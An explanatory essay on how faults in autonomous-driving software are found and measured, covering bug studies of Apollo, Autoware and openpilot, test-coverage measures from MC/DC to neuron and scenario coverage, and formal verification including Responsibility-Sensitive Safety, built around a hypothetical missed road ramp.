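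Open-source projects publish their corrections, so researchers can study bugs that were found and fixed. The best-known study of this kind, *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020), covers Autoware and Apollo, which is developed by the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers collected the contents of both repositories up to July 2019 and found 766 accepted pull requests with words such as "fix", "error" or "fault" in the title or tags. Two researchers read each one separately and then settled their differences, leaving 499 bugs, which they sorted into 13 root causes and 20 symptoms.

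| Root cause | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 139 | 27.9% |
| Incorrect configuration | 136 | 27.3% |
| Incorrect documentation | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wrong or missing assignment of a value | 47 | 9.4% |
| Incorrect condition | 30 | 6.0% |
| Numerical error | 29 | 5.8% |
| Missing check | 20 | 4.0% |
| Memory error | 15 | 3.0% |
| Timing of parallel tasks | 6 | 1.2% |
| Four smaller categories | 28 | 5.6% |

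Memory errors and mistakes in the timing of parallel tasks, which tools and coding rules target most directly, account for only 21 of the 499 bugs. Garcia and colleagues infer that such errors are rare in driving software. The low count may also mean that programmers removed most of them before submitting their code, or that many remain unnoticed. Incorrect algorithms are harder to find by inspection. Correcting one took 104 lines of code on average, and a tool that looks for known patterns of error can't determine what the algorithm should have been.

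Many of the bugs posed no danger on the road. The most common symptom, seen in 81 cases, was that the software would not compile or install. But 140 bugs directly affected driving, for instance by producing a wrong speed or a bad path, and 90 of those were in the planning code.

Very few of the 499 bugs resemble a collision with debris. Only four involved errors in handling obstacles, such as misjudging the distance to one. The object-detection software had 55 bugs, of which 28 were crashes or build failures. The 13 root causes don't include a badly trained network. A developer who retrained a detector after it missed a ramp might publish only a new file of weights, which a search for corrected code could easily overlook. The low count of obstacle errors is therefore weak evidence that the systems detected debris well.

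Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied the same two projects with data up to November 2023. They started from 15,099 accepted pull requests and identified 1,331 bug fixes, each confined to a single file. Two researchers who had contributed to the projects labelled each fix. The most common code changes were corrections to the way one part of the program calls another (23.9%) and to "if" statements (18.3%). By purpose, 22.9% of the fixes improved path planning, while only 2.3% changed how the software interprets sensor data. The single-file rule made labelling easier but excluded repairs that spread across several files.

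One example shows that a dangerous mistake can look ordinary. The code checked whether the latest message from perception was too old to use. If it was, the code should have cleared the signals in that message, but it cleared those in a message from an external source instead, so the outdated perception data remained in use. The fix replaced the word "external" with "perception" in one line. Both versions are valid code, so a compiler would not detect the mistake. A careful reviewer could have caught it, because the line above names the message that had expired.

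Openpilot, a driver-assistance program from the company comma.ai, has a different mix of bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study that found 235 bugs in openpilot from 1,293 pull requests and 694 issues. The largest group, 31%, was in the software that connects openpilot to the car, and 26% were in planning and control. Connection bugs are probably so common because openpilot worked with more than 120 car models by the end of 2021, and each model accepts commands in its own way.

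### What the tools report

The bug studies count faults that people noticed, so researchers have also run static analysis on the same projects to find ones they missed. Cheng and colleagues applied CodeQL to 20 releases of Apollo, Autoware and AirSim, a driving simulator. Nearly 60% of the weaknesses it reported were possible integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its place in memory and wraps around. For example, if a program stores the number of lidar points in 16 bits, the count can reach 65,535, and one more point resets it to zero. Another 16% were failures to check input.

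These weaknesses were concentrated in perception code and often survived for more than six months, through several releases, even though the projects could have run the same free tool. The tool's reports are only warnings, however, and some of the overflows may need numbers that no sensor will ever produce. The researchers also chose their queries mainly from lists of common security weaknesses, so the percentages depend partly on what they were looking for.

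Warnings can also be concentrated in the least important code. *Quality and Technical Debt* (2020), a project essay from DESOSA 2020, reports that the analysis tool SonarQube flagged 14 bugs in openpilot and gave the program an E for reliability, but most of the bugs were in non-critical places such as tests and debugging tools. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a tool that searches for failures in simulation, found 17 previously unknown bugs in Autoware, which shows that reviewers and users had not found all of the faults that affect driving.

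*Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (Tabani et al., 2019) measured Apollo's compliance with many of the standard's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing, which cover more than individual coding mistakes. The researchers had reason to expect problems, because driving software is larger and more complex than other software in a car, and much of it was written for the mainstream market and later adopted for driving. A company that reuses a general-purpose library has to justify code that was not written to meet the standard.

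Full compliance would not save the ramp, though, because the standard deals with malfunctions and the manhole filter works as its programmer intended.

### How many faults might remain

Engineers often measure code quality by *fault density*, the number of faults per thousand lines. Garcia and colleagues give line counts, which allow a rough estimate. Apollo had 243 bugs in 344,580 lines, or about 0.7 per thousand. Autoware had 256 in 178,762 lines, or about 1.4 per thousand (1.2 without duplicates). At Apollo's density, a program of a million lines would have about 700 bugs.

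These are faults that somebody had already found and fixed, including mistakes in the documentation, and they don't show how many remained. A project with diligent testers will find more faults and look worse by this measure than one where nobody checks. Density also counts a fault that spoils a menu the same as one that deletes a ramp.

A small number of remaining faults can matter in a large fleet, as a calculation with invented assumptions illustrates. Of Apollo's 243 bugs, 100 directly affected driving. Suppose another 100 such faults are still in the code, and a third of them are as obscure as the rarest IBM faults in Edward Adams's data, which each caused one failure in 5,000 years. A fleet of 5,000 cars running day and night would then have about 33 driving failures a year from these obscure faults alone. Most might be harmless, such as a brief error in speed on an empty road.

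If better review removed nine-tenths of the remaining faults, the fleet would have about three such failures a year. Review is clearly worth the effort, but to support a safety claim, an assessor would need to know how many faults were left and how often each one caused a failure. Reviewers can report only the faults they found.

### From public code to commercial fleets

The companies that run driverless taxis keep most of their code and bug records private, so outsiders can't calculate even a rough bug density for them. Apollo and Autoware are the nearest substitutes. Companies use both, and both are divided into perception, planning and control, as many commercial systems have been. Their public bug records are good evidence that certain mistakes, such as clearing the wrong message, happen in real driving software.

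These studies are much weaker evidence of how often those mistakes happen elsewhere, because even the two public projects differ a great deal. Path planning accounts for 27.3% of the fixes in Autoware but 9.2% in Apollo. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because Autoware has a larger planning module and accepts more work from outside contributors, while Apollo's maintainers tend to accept changes from Baidu's own employees. A private project with paid testers and a fleet on the road could differ from both. A company that relies on an end-to-end network would have fewer hand-written planning rules to get wrong, and more of its mistakes would be in training data, which these studies didn't examine.

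Waymo (2020) describes testing as a continuous loop of structured tests, simulation and driving on public roads. Engineers might run a scenario on a private track and use the result to create more tests. Mike Curtiss of Waymo spoke about testing at BugBash, a conference on software reliability. The organiser, Antithesis, sums up his advice as "Shift left, fix fast, simulate constantly". "Shift left" means testing earlier in development, when mistakes are easier to correct. Curtiss also said that the usual problems of software testing, such as edge cases that are hard to reach, get worse at Waymo's scale.

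This advice fits the case of the manhole filter, which looked fine when read but would have failed in a simulation with a ramp in the lane. However, the advice comes from a company's description of its own work, which gives no figures for the faults that reviewers catch or miss.

### AI as author, reviewer and investigator

Programmers now get much of their code from language models, but there is little evidence about AI-written driving software. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which five chatbots wrote C++ code and a static analysis tool checked it against the MISRA C++ rules. All five broke rules, DeepSeek's model least often and Meta's most often. The paper concludes that nobody should rely on such code in safety-critical applications without a thorough manual review or static analysis. Newer models have replaced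 the ones tested, so the ranking has little value now. A count of rule violations is also a poor guide to safety, since the manhole filter could follow every rule and still be unsafe.

AI may be more useful for deciding where to look. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used static analysis to map 1,857 source files in Autoware and choose candidates for tests on the running software. The map contains 2,749 places where the program makes a decision with an "if" or "switch" statement, and 1,816 where a parameter can affect the program. Reviewers who wanted to question every threshold as they should have questioned the 0.20 would have thousands of places to check, and a model could help sort them. However, the Autoware study was designed to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, which is different from checking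 whether a filter might delete a ramp.

The most direct evidence is about diagnosing faults after a failure. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to investigate incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An investigation usually starts with a short report and several gigabytes of recorded data. Conventional tools first pick out the relevant data, and a language model condenses it into a timeline. Several AI agents then look for the cause separately, each with its own method, and the system ranks an explanation higher if more than one agent reached it.

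The report often includes a guess about the cause, which can mislead the investigation. So only one agent sees the guess, and it has to look for evidence for and against it. This precaution helped in one case, where an agent working alone had followed a misleading guess. In another case, the agent that saw the guess was the only one to get the explanation completely right.

The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents, using the code as it was before each repair. The system included the faulty file in its top three suggestions in ten cases, compared with eight for the single agent. It typically cost $8.69 per incident, while the single agent cost $0.94. The system had more trouble explaining the failures. One human expert accepted at least one of its top three explanations in nine cases, and the other did so in four. In three cases, the system named the right file but neither expert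 accepted its explanation.

With only 12 incidents from one company, the difference between ten and eight could easily be due to chance. Every incident also had a known repair that the experts could use to judge the answers. If a gap in the training data had caused a missed ramp, Seegers and colleagues could not have scored it the same way, because there would have been no faulty file to find.

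## What test coverage measures, and what it leaves out

*Test coverage* is the share of a defined set, such as the lines of a program, that the tests have exercised. The tests for the manhole filter ran every line of it, so they achieved 100% line coverage even though the filter deletes a steel ramp. A computer can calculate coverage automatically, and it gives testers a point at which to stop.

### Lines, branches and conditions

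Suppose a car uses this rule to decide whether to brake for an object:

```
if in_lane and (camera_score > 0.5 or lidar_height > 0.20):
    brake()
```

The car brakes if the object is in its lane and either the camera's neural network gives it a high enough score or the lidar measures it as more than 20 centimetres high.

*Statement coverage* is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. A single test in which the car brakes runs both lines, so coverage is 100% even though nobody has checked that the car ever refrains from braking.

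*Branch coverage* counts the outcomes of each decision, so it also requires a test in which the car doesn't brake. A tester could use a fallen traffic cone that the camera recognises, first in the car's lane and then in the next one. These two tests give 100% branch coverage, but the lidar doesn't affect either result, so both would still pass if the programmer had typed 20 instead of 0.20.

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain the method for aircraft software. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. The braking rule has three conditions, and these four tests are enough:

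| Object | In lane? | Camera score above 0.5? | Higher than 0.20 m? | Car should brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen cone, 0.15 m high, score 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same cone in the next lane | No | Yes | No | No |
| Plastic bag, 0.05 m high, score 0.1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Overturned truck, 2.5 m high, score 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The two cone tests differ only in the lane, but the car brakes in only one, so the lane condition works. Similarly, comparing the bag with the cone in the car's lane shows that the camera score condition works, and comparing the bag with the truck shows that the height condition works. If the programmer had typed 20 instead of 0.20 for the height threshold, the car would not brake for the truck, and the test would fail.

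Testing every combination of answers to n conditions would take 2ⁿ tests. That is only eight here, but Hayhurst and colleagues report aircraft code with decisions of 36 conditions or more. Thirty-six conditions have 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to test at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC needs 37 tests. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) reports that a looser version, masking MC/DC, can need as few as 12. Earlier research found the looser version about as good at revealing defects. Such long decisions are rare, though. About 81% of the decisions in the aircraft code had a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond branch coverage.

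ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, grades testing methods as highly recommended, recommended or neither. According to *Assisted Coverage Closure* (Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues, 2015), it highly recommends both branch coverage and MC/DC for code rated D, the highest risk. For code rated A, it highly recommends statement coverage and recommends the other two. Rapita Systems' *Supporting ISO 26262 ASIL D software verification for EasyMile* describes coverage analysis of a driverless-vehicle manufacturer's D-rated code for hazard detection and braking.

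### How a fault survives full coverage

The steel ramp is 15 centimetres high and gets a camera score of 0.2. When it lies in the car's lane, the three conditions have the same answers as for the plastic bag, so the car drives into it. MC/DC doesn't require a test with the ramp, because the bag test already covers that combination of answers. A fifth test using the ramp would reveal the problem, but the coverage figure gives testers no reason to add it.

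The height limit is wrong, and the four tests would give the same results and the same 100% coverage with any limit from 15 centimetres to just under 2.5 metres.

Real driving code contains many numbers like this. *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists some of the thresholds in Apollo. One removes any cluster of fewer than three lidar points. A test with two points and one with ten would cover both outcomes, and both tests would pass with any minimum from three to ten. A low ramp far down the road might return only two points. Users can also raise this threshold in a configuration file, which could make the car miss more objects without changing the code or its coverage.

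*Mutation coverage* is a stricter measure. A tool makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing 0.20 with 0.30, and counts how many cause a test to fail. All four braking tests would still pass after that change, so the tester would know to add objects close to the limit. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) points out that even 100% MC/DC does not guarantee the absence of faults. Mutation coverage doesn't either, because tests with objects 19 and 21 centimetres high would confirm that the limit is 20 centimetres, but not that this limit is safe.

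A missing case is even harder to notice. If the designers never considered objects that tip up, the program has no code to handle them, and coverage can still reach 100%. For this reason, aircraft developers write their tests from the requirements and measure code coverage afterwards. According to Nellis and colleagues, a line that no test has run may then indicate a requirement the testers forgot, a feature nobody asked for, a vague requirement, or code the program can never reach. These findings are useful, but they all come from examining code that already exists.

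Testers can also measure how well their tests cover the requirements. Applied Intuition's *Using Domain Coverage to Measure an Automated Driving System's Performance* says the biggest assumption behind this measure is that the developers have captured the right requirements. That assumption is false when there is a specification gap.

### Figures for real driving code

In *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran all the tests that came with a version of Autoware. Only 40 of its 103 packages had tests, and the tests covered 17.7% of lines overall. The perception and sensing modules had no tests that would run. Wang and colleagues say this is because these modules depend more on neural networks and sensors than on the logic of the code. In Apollo, by contrast, 159 of the 621 test files that Peng and colleagues counted were for perception.

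Most of the untested Autoware code was in files and functions that the tests never reached. In the functions with branches that they did reach, the tests ran 89.4% of the lines on average. The lines they missed can still matter. In one file, the tests never ran the code that handles motion-sensor messages that arrive too late, and Chen and colleagues found a bug in the handling of outdated messages.

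Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write tests. Many didn't compile, and even with an improved method the model's tests covered only 23% of the lines in functions that the developers had already tested. Newer models can probably do better, but higher coverage would not ensure that the tests check for the right behaviour. A model given the code for the braking rule might well write a test that passes when the car ignores a 15-centimetre ramp, because that is what the code does. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that people who write tests from code tend to make the same mistake.

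Driving the whole system in simulation exercises code that small tests miss. *DriveFuzz* tested Autoware this way for six hours, and coverage soon levelled off at about 32%. Much of the remaining code, such as graphics and alternative controllers, was irrelevant to the drive, so 100% was not a realistic target. The more serious problem is that the car kept colliding and breaking speed limits in new situations after coverage levelled off, so a tester who stopped at that point would have missed those failures.

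*Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022) also found that driving through eight junctions gave nearly the same line coverage of Apollo's planning code as driving on a much larger map of San Francisco, because the code treats many junctions alike. For example, it handles a right turn on a green light the same way as driving straight on.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest coverage figures. Its simulated drives, designed around the structure of Apollo's planner, reached 83.63% of the planner's functions and 63.22% of its decision outcomes, after some exclusions. They also revealed 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which were traced to 15 causes. The coverage figures do not show how many other causes remain in the code that the tests ran.

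### Neuron coverage

Testers learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage. The same short program processes every image, multiplying numbers by weights, adding the results and passing them on. A photograph of an empty road runs practically all of the program's lines, the same ones that a photograph of the ramp runs.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called *neuron coverage*. A neural network consists of many units, called neurons, each of which calculates one number from the numbers it receives. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If 600 of a network's 1,000 neurons do so during the tests, coverage is 60%.

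*DeepXplore* compared neuron coverage with line coverage on ten random inputs and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of test thoroughness. It was certainly harder to achieve, since a full set of 10,000 test images reached between 57.7% and 83.6% neuron coverage on three networks that recognize handwritten digits.

High neuron coverage can be easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage, and reports that networks could still behave wrongly after reaching full coverage. Coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold, so a percentage means little by itself.

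Researchers proposed finer measures, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. *K-multisection coverage* records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides it into k equal sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10, the tests must produce a value between 0 and 1, another between 1 and 2, and so on, to reach every section. *Neuron boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the training range. Unfamiliar debris might push some neurons outside that range, but the ramp might not, because it looks like ordinary road.

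Testers want higher coverage to reveal more faults, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images designed to increase neuron coverage. The higher coverage led to fewer defects found and less natural images. A neuron can be active whether the network's answer is right or wrong, so activating more neurons need not expose more defects, and strange images may be the easiest way to activate the last few.

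Research on neuron coverage has continued. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen criteria that researchers proposed between 2017 and 2024. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of them, which looks at whole layers of neurons together. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies neuron coverage to much bigger networks, but leaves out some criteria because they need too much computation. For one of these, a neural version of MC/DC, the work grows with the square of both the number of neurons and the number of tests, so a million neurons and 1,000 tests would take about 10¹⁸ steps. After nine years of this research, assessors still have no neuron-coverage percentage that would justify trusting a detector to spot a ramp.

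### Coverage of road situations

Testers can also ignore the software's structure and count the situations they have put the car in. For *scenario coverage*, they describe a type of situation by its parameters, split each parameter into a few values, and measure what share of the combinations they have tested. An object lying in the road might have these parameters:

| Parameter | Values | Number |
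|---|---|---|
| Height | Under 5 cm, 5–15 cm, 15–30 cm, 30–100 cm, over 100 cm | 5 |
| Material | Metal, rubber, wood, plastic, cardboard, cloth | 6 |
| Position | Left of lane, centre, right of lane, across the lane, across two lanes | 5 |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, dusk, night | 4 |
| Car's speed | 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 mph | 6 |
| Traffic | None, vehicle ahead, vehicle alongside, vehicle close behind | 4 |

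Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 14,400 combinations, which one computer could simulate in five days at half a minute each. But splitting every parameter twice as finely would raise the number 64-fold, to 921,600, and the same computer would need most of a year. Adding ten more parameters with four values each, such as rain, road slope and dirt on the camera, would turn the original 14,400 into about 15 billion.

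*Combinatorial sampling* avoids most of this work. In its simplest form, pairwise testing, every value of each parameter must appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Six parameters form 15 pairs, so each test covers 15 pairs of values at once. Material and speed have 36 combinations, so the debris case needs at least 36 tests, and a good algorithm might produce a set of about 40. Covering every combination of values for any three parameters takes at least 180 tests, still far fewer than 14,400.

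The saving depends on two or three particular values being enough to trigger a fault. Suppose the car misses the ramp only if the ramp is metal, it is dusk, and a vehicle ahead hides the ramp until late. Those three parameters have 96 combinations, so 40 tests can include at most 42% of them. If the failure also requires a speed of 65 miles an hour, there are 576 combinations, and the tests can include at most 7%.

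Real failures can depend on several specific conditions occurring together. Foretellix's *The Cruise Recall* describes how a driverless car from the robotaxi company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's chief executive blamed a combination of the vehicles' positions, which part of the bus was visible, the car's speed and when the bus braked. Cruise's fleet of about 200 driverless cars had driven around a million miles before the crash.

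Even testing every combination covers only the parameters on the list. The debris table has no parameter for whether an object tips up, so a developer could test all 14,400 combinations with objects that stay flat. It also has no parameter for shape, which differs between a chicken coop and a kitchen table even though both are wood. Testers can add parameters once they think of them, but they cannot calculate what share of all possible situations the list covers, because nobody knows the total.

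The choice of parameters can exclude debris. Kim and colleagues built their scenarios from 80 transitions between traffic situations, such as going from lane following to an emergency stop, and 32 kinds of behaviour by other vehicles. None of the 2,560 possible pairings, some of which their simulator could not run, includes an object lying in the road.

### The case for scenario coverage

Supporters of scenario coverage accept that the list of scenarios is incomplete but argue that the alternatives are worse. Foretellix expects failures from unusual combinations of circumstances to become common once companies run tens of thousands of driverless cars, and it would rather find them in simulation than on public roads. It also wants developers to test each fix on many variations of the crash that prompted it, since a fix that works for one bus at one speed may fail at another. Foretellix and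 Applied Intuition both sell software for this kind of testing, so they have a commercial interest in promoting it.

Foretellix compares this method to the one chipmakers use to check designs with billions of transistors before production. The comparison supports the method for known parameters, but it works less well for debris, because designers define the signals a chip can receive, whereas debris can be anything a truck can carry.

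According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), two safety standards also set out frameworks for defining and measuring this kind of coverage. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a system fault, and UL 4600 deals with the safety of autonomous products.

Supporters of scenario tables have a good practical argument when it comes to road debris. A scenario table shows whether anyone has tested a low metal object at dusk, which a count of miles or code lines does not. An engineer who finds that cell empty can run the missing test the same day. The test might reveal that the 20-centimetre limit is wrong, even though the braking rule already had 100% MC/DC.

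## Which parts of a driving system can be proved correct

A tester who tries objects 19 and 21 centimetres high has to assume that the car treats other heights the same way. *Formal verification* removes this assumption by proving mathematically that a program, or a model of one, meets a written specification for every permitted input.

The braking rule from the previous section makes the car brake for an object in its lane if the object's camera score is above 0.5 or the lidar measures it as higher than 20 centimetres. Suppose the specification requires the car to brake for everything in its lane that the lidar measures as higher than 20 centimetres. The proof that the rule meets this specification is short, since any such object satisfies the rule's height condition. The proof covers infinitely many heights and every possible camera score, which no set of tests could do.

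If the specification instead requires the car to brake for objects higher than 10 centimetres, the proof fails. A verification tool could then produce a counterexample, such as an object with the steel ramp's height of 15 centimetres and camera score of 0.2. The tool could expose a problem that tests with 100% MC/DC coverage missed, but only if somebody had already decided that the car must brake for objects that low.

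The proof also assumes that the lidar's measurements are correct. If the lidar measured the ramp as three centimetres high, the car could drive into it without violating either specification. A height of NaN (not a number) would have the same effect.

### How the methods work

*Model checking* represents a system as a set of states with possible steps between them, and a program explores every state the system can reach. For planning software, a state might record whether the latest perception message is fresh, out of date or cleared, and the specification might forbid the planner to use an out-of-date message. In the bug that Chen and colleagues describe, the code cleared the wrong message. A model checker applied to that logic would find the sequence in which the perception data expires, the program clears the external message and the planner keeps using the old data. Exploring every state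 becomes difficult as the number of states grows. Thirty yes-or-no variables can produce more than a billion states, and a car's speed and position vary continuously.

*Theorem proving* can handle continuous quantities. A person writes a proof, usually with help from software, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives a small example of a particle that circles a central point and may spiral inwards. Its position (x, y) changes at the rates x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy, where u is zero or negative. The particle starts at distance 1 from the centre, and the goal is to prove that it never gets farther away. The square of its distance, x² + y², changes at the rate 2xx′ + 2yy′, which simplifies to 2u(x² + y²). This is never positive, so the distance cannot grow. The proof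 holds for every permitted u at every moment. For larger systems, people have to find much longer proofs.

*Neural-network verification* calculates what a network can output for a whole range of inputs. Suppose a toy detector reads two pixels, each with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes twice the first minus the second, which must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The detector's score is 0.9 minus 0.4 times that number, so it lies between 0.58 and 0.82. The detector lists an object when the score is above 0.5, so it lists one for every combination of brightnesses in the range. In a large network, the calculated bounds tend to get looser with every layer, until they include low scores that the network would never produce. The verification tool then splits the problem into smaller pieces and checks each one, which can take a very long time.

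### Proofs of whole programs

The best-known proof of a complete working program is for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls memory and keeps programs apart, so in a car it could stop a crash in the music player from corrupting the braking software. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C meet its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took them about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

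Another project dealt with CompCert, a compiler that turns C source code into machine instructions. Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) describes a proof that these instructions behave as the source code does. The work took about 42,000 lines and three person-years. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports later tests of CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs. The other compilers all produced wrong instructions for some programs, but the researchers found no such error in the verified parts of CompCert after about six years of computing time.

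The Apollo driving software has 344,580 lines of code, about 40 times as many as seL4, so proving it correct at the same rate as seL4 would take about 800 person-years. Automatic tools need less human effort, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on a yearly competition between them. But those tools mainly check programs in C and Java, and most of Apollo and Autoware is written in C++.

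AI could reduce the human work by writing the proofs. Engineers would not have to trust the AI, because a proof assistant checks an AI-written proof in the same way as a human one and rejects any invalid step. If AI did 99% of the work, 800 person-years would fall to eight. This would help most with software that changes often, because an update can invalidate the old proof. But a proof assistant does not check whether the specification is the right one. An AI that derived the specification from the braking code might copy the code's figure of 20 centimetres and then prove that the code meets it, even if the figure is wrong.

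### A proved safe distance

The best-known attempt to write a specification for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of at most one death per billion hours of driving. They calculated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a system met this target, so they proposed to prove instead that the planner never causes a crash.

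RSS turns common-sense rules into mathematics. One of them is not to hit anyone from behind. A car has to keep at least this distance from the vehicle ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, ρ is the response time, and a is the car's maximum acceleration during that time. The car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the vehicle ahead is assumed to brake at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

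The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. If the gap shrinks to d and the car responds as the rule requires, both vehicles stop without touching. A car that starts with a safe gap therefore either keeps a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies when it next moves off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this proof by induction to show that the car never hits the vehicle ahead.

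Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameter values to regulators. For example, a car travelling at 65 miles an hour (29.1 m/s) might have a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of at least 6 m/s². For a ramp lying in the lane, w is zero and the last term disappears. The car covers 14.8 metres before it brakes and 75.3 metres while braking, so d is about 90 metres.

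The proof assumes that perception has added the ramp to the object list by then. If perception adds it at 60 metres instead, the car would hit it at about 42 miles an hour with the same response. If perception never adds it, the car can hit the ramp at full speed even though the planner obeys the rule for every listed object.

Traffic can hide the ramp even from a perfect detector. If the vehicle ahead is also travelling at 65 miles an hour and brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the formula allows a gap of only 37 metres. If that vehicle is a five-metre van that swerves 20 metres before the ramp, the car first sees the ramp from 62 metres away, too late to stop. RSS has another rule about taking care where visibility is limited, but on a busy freeway there is nearly always a vehicle blocking the view. To be sure of stopping, the car would have to stay 90 metres behind every vehicle it follows.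 The formula gives the same gap if B is infinite, which treats every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that choice because traffic could not flow normally.

Debris can also break the assumption about B. A ladder that falls from a truck and catches on the road surface might stop faster than any vehicle could brake. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of RSS, developers who have a safety proof still need to detect, while the car is driving, whether the proof applies.

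To check sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would compare perception with large sets of recordings in which the true positions of objects are known, and have at least two independent subsystems look for each object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough, instead of a billion hours of driving. This statistical argument depends on the subsystems failing independently.

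### What researchers have checked in Autoware

Control is the easiest stage to describe in equations. Ishii, at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, studied Autoware's control program. The program picks a target point on the planned path and calculates a steering angle and an acceleration, by default every 0.03 seconds.

The equations for a turning car contain sines and tangents, which make proofs difficult in KeYmaera X, the proof assistant Ishii used, so he adapted a simpler model of a robot that follows target points. Its controller may choose any curve and acceleration within certain limits, and the proof covers every program that stays within them. For example, the range of speeds allowed at the target must be at least as wide as the largest possible change in speed in one step. Otherwise the car could go from too slow to too fast between two commands. Ishii proved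 that the car in this model stays close to the planned path and can reach the target.

He recorded simulated drives on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district and checked the recordings against the limits, but did not prove that Autoware's code stays within them. Autoware reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres a second in speed. For these drives, the proof and these checks together support the claim that Autoware follows its planned path accurately, but the car would also follow a path that led over a ramp.

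Earlier work at JAIST tested how Autoware as a whole reacts to other traffic. The specification came from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA), which defines a "careful driver" as the minimum standard for self-driving systems. This imaginary driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The software should avoid any collision that the careful driver would avoid.

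Tran, Tomita and Aoki (2025), in *Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios*, simulated another vehicle pulling into the car's lane, leaving the lane to reveal a stopped vehicle, or braking suddenly. They wrote precise requirements as formulas in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for stating what must always or eventually happen. According to *A Runtime Verification Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the simulator records each drive, and a model checker tests the record against the formulas. This method can reliably find a violation in a recorded drive, but it cannot rule out violations in drives that nobody simulated.

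Autoware crashed in all three kinds of event, in cases where the careful driver would not:

| Event | Speed of the Autoware car | Details | Crashed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle pulls into the lane | 30 km/h | Other vehicle at 10 km/h, 11 m ahead | Lidar alone, and camera with lidar |
| Vehicle leaves the lane | 50 km/h | Stopped vehicle 45.8 m ahead | Lidar alone, and camera with lidar |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20 km/h | Other vehicle brakes at 1 g | Camera with lidar |

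The second case is the most similar to road debris, because the car has to react to a stationary object that another vehicle was hiding. With the same illustrative values as before, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of 26 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. The car was almost 46 metres from the object when the other vehicle began to leave the lane, so it had room to stop even if it took a second to see the object.

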